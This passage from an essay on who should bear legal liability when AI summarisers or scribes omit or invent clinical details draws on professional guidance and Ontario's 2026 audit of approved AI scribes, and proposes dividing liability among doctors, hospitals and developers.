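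Both experiments suggest that doctors have a legal reason to follow AI, especially when it raises an alarm. If radiologists expect a jury to punish them for overruling a correct alert, they may order more tests after false alerts too. A summary that omits a nodule raises no alarm, so this legal pressure doesn't lead the doctor to look for the nodule.

### What professional bodies expect

Professional guidance generally leaves clinical decisions to the clinician but calls on institutions to make the software safe to use. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for decisions they take with AI. In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England tells clinicians to review the output before they rely on it. It also warns NHS organisations that they may be liable for claims and that there is little case law. It advises that software that uses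 generative AI to summarise will probably qualify as a medical device, which is a broader view than the FDA takes of text summaries.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends formal governance, checks for risk and bias, staff training, continuous quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. These measures could reveal that a summariser drops old findings, a problem individual doctors would struggle to discover. But the guidance does not set a maximum omission rate or a minimum review time. A patient's lawyer could still cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

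The American Medical Association (AMA) wants liability to fall on those best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under its policy, an organisation that requires doctors to use AI, and so prevents them from reducing the risk, should bear the liability. The AMA also wants developers of autonomous diagnostic systems to accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. That clause may not cover a summariser whose summaries a doctor must approve, because it is not autonomous, at least formally. The AMA represents physicians and has an interest in limiting their liability.

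### Ontario's approved scribes

If liability depends on institutions choosing software carefully, the quality of their vetting matters. Ontario's government had approved 20 AI scribe vendors for healthcare providers to buy from. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had tested them. Each scribe had processed two simulated consultations, and all 20 showed some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

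The province approved the 20 scribes even though 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, 17 missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and nine fabricated information. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 11 vendors had not submitted the required third-party reports or security certification, and five had not submitted the required assessments of security threats or privacy.

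Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in appointments. This is a fair point about patient harm, which the tests did not measure, but a weak defence of the approvals, because testing is meant to find such errors before doctors use the software. The procurement agency, Supply Ontario, agreed or partly agreed with all five recommendations on AI procurement.

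Two consultations are also too few to show that a scribe is safe. A scribe that made a serious error in 10% of consultations would have an 81% chance of passing both tests. A doctor who bought an approved scribe could cite the approval as evidence of reasonable care in choosing it, but would still have to check each note. The Auditor General, Shelley Spence, asked her own doctor to check the transcript after a visit. That doctor could compare it with a conversation that had just ended, which the doctor in the nodule case could not do.

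### Whether to move liability away from clinicians

There are good reasons to keep some liability with the doctor. The doctor knows why the patient has come, can ask questions and can notice when a summary does not fit the patient. A doctor who could never be liable for relying on a summary would have less reason to open the old CT report. Doctors already carry malpractice insurance, and an injured patient can easily identify the doctor who made the decision. A developer may not be able to tell from its own records that a hospital had set a date limit or failed to connect its radiology system.

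Liability improves safety only if the person who faces it can take the necessary precaution. A doctor cannot read 58,000 words in five minutes, so the threat of a lawsuit may instead lead doctors to avoid useful software or order unnecessary scans. A hospital can take a cheaper precaution, such as running a separate search for unresolved nodules. If the search costs $200,000 a year and the hospital produces 50,000 summaries, it costs $4 per summary, compared with $585 for a doctor's full reading. The hospital can also see patterns across thousands of patients, and a developer can correct a fault for all its customers at once.

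Strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless, would give developers a strong reason to reduce omissions. It could also encourage them to mention every trivial finding, which would protect them but make the summary too long to use. Small developers might leave the market or be unable to pay. Holding hospitals liable avoids some of these problems, since hospitals choose and configure the software and usually have insurance. The Ontario audit is a reason to make this liability depend on evidence of real testing, because an institution's approval alone proves little.

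The most workable way to divide liability would be by what each party could have checked or changed. Doctors would remain liable for ignoring evidence they had seen and for skipping short checks that the patient's complaint called for. Hospitals would be liable for the data they excluded, the time they allowed and the tests they failed to run. Developers would be liable for defects and for error rates they knew about but did not disclose. Courts would still have to decide which checks were short and obvious enough to expect, which would often require expert witnesses.

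Under this division, both the doctor and the hospital could be liable to the former smoker with a cough, because either a one-minute search or a separate program would have found the nodule. If the same patient had come in with a sprained ankle, the doctor would not be liable, but the hospital could be. Under current negligence law, that patient might have a claim only against whoever failed to arrange the repeat scan three years earlier.
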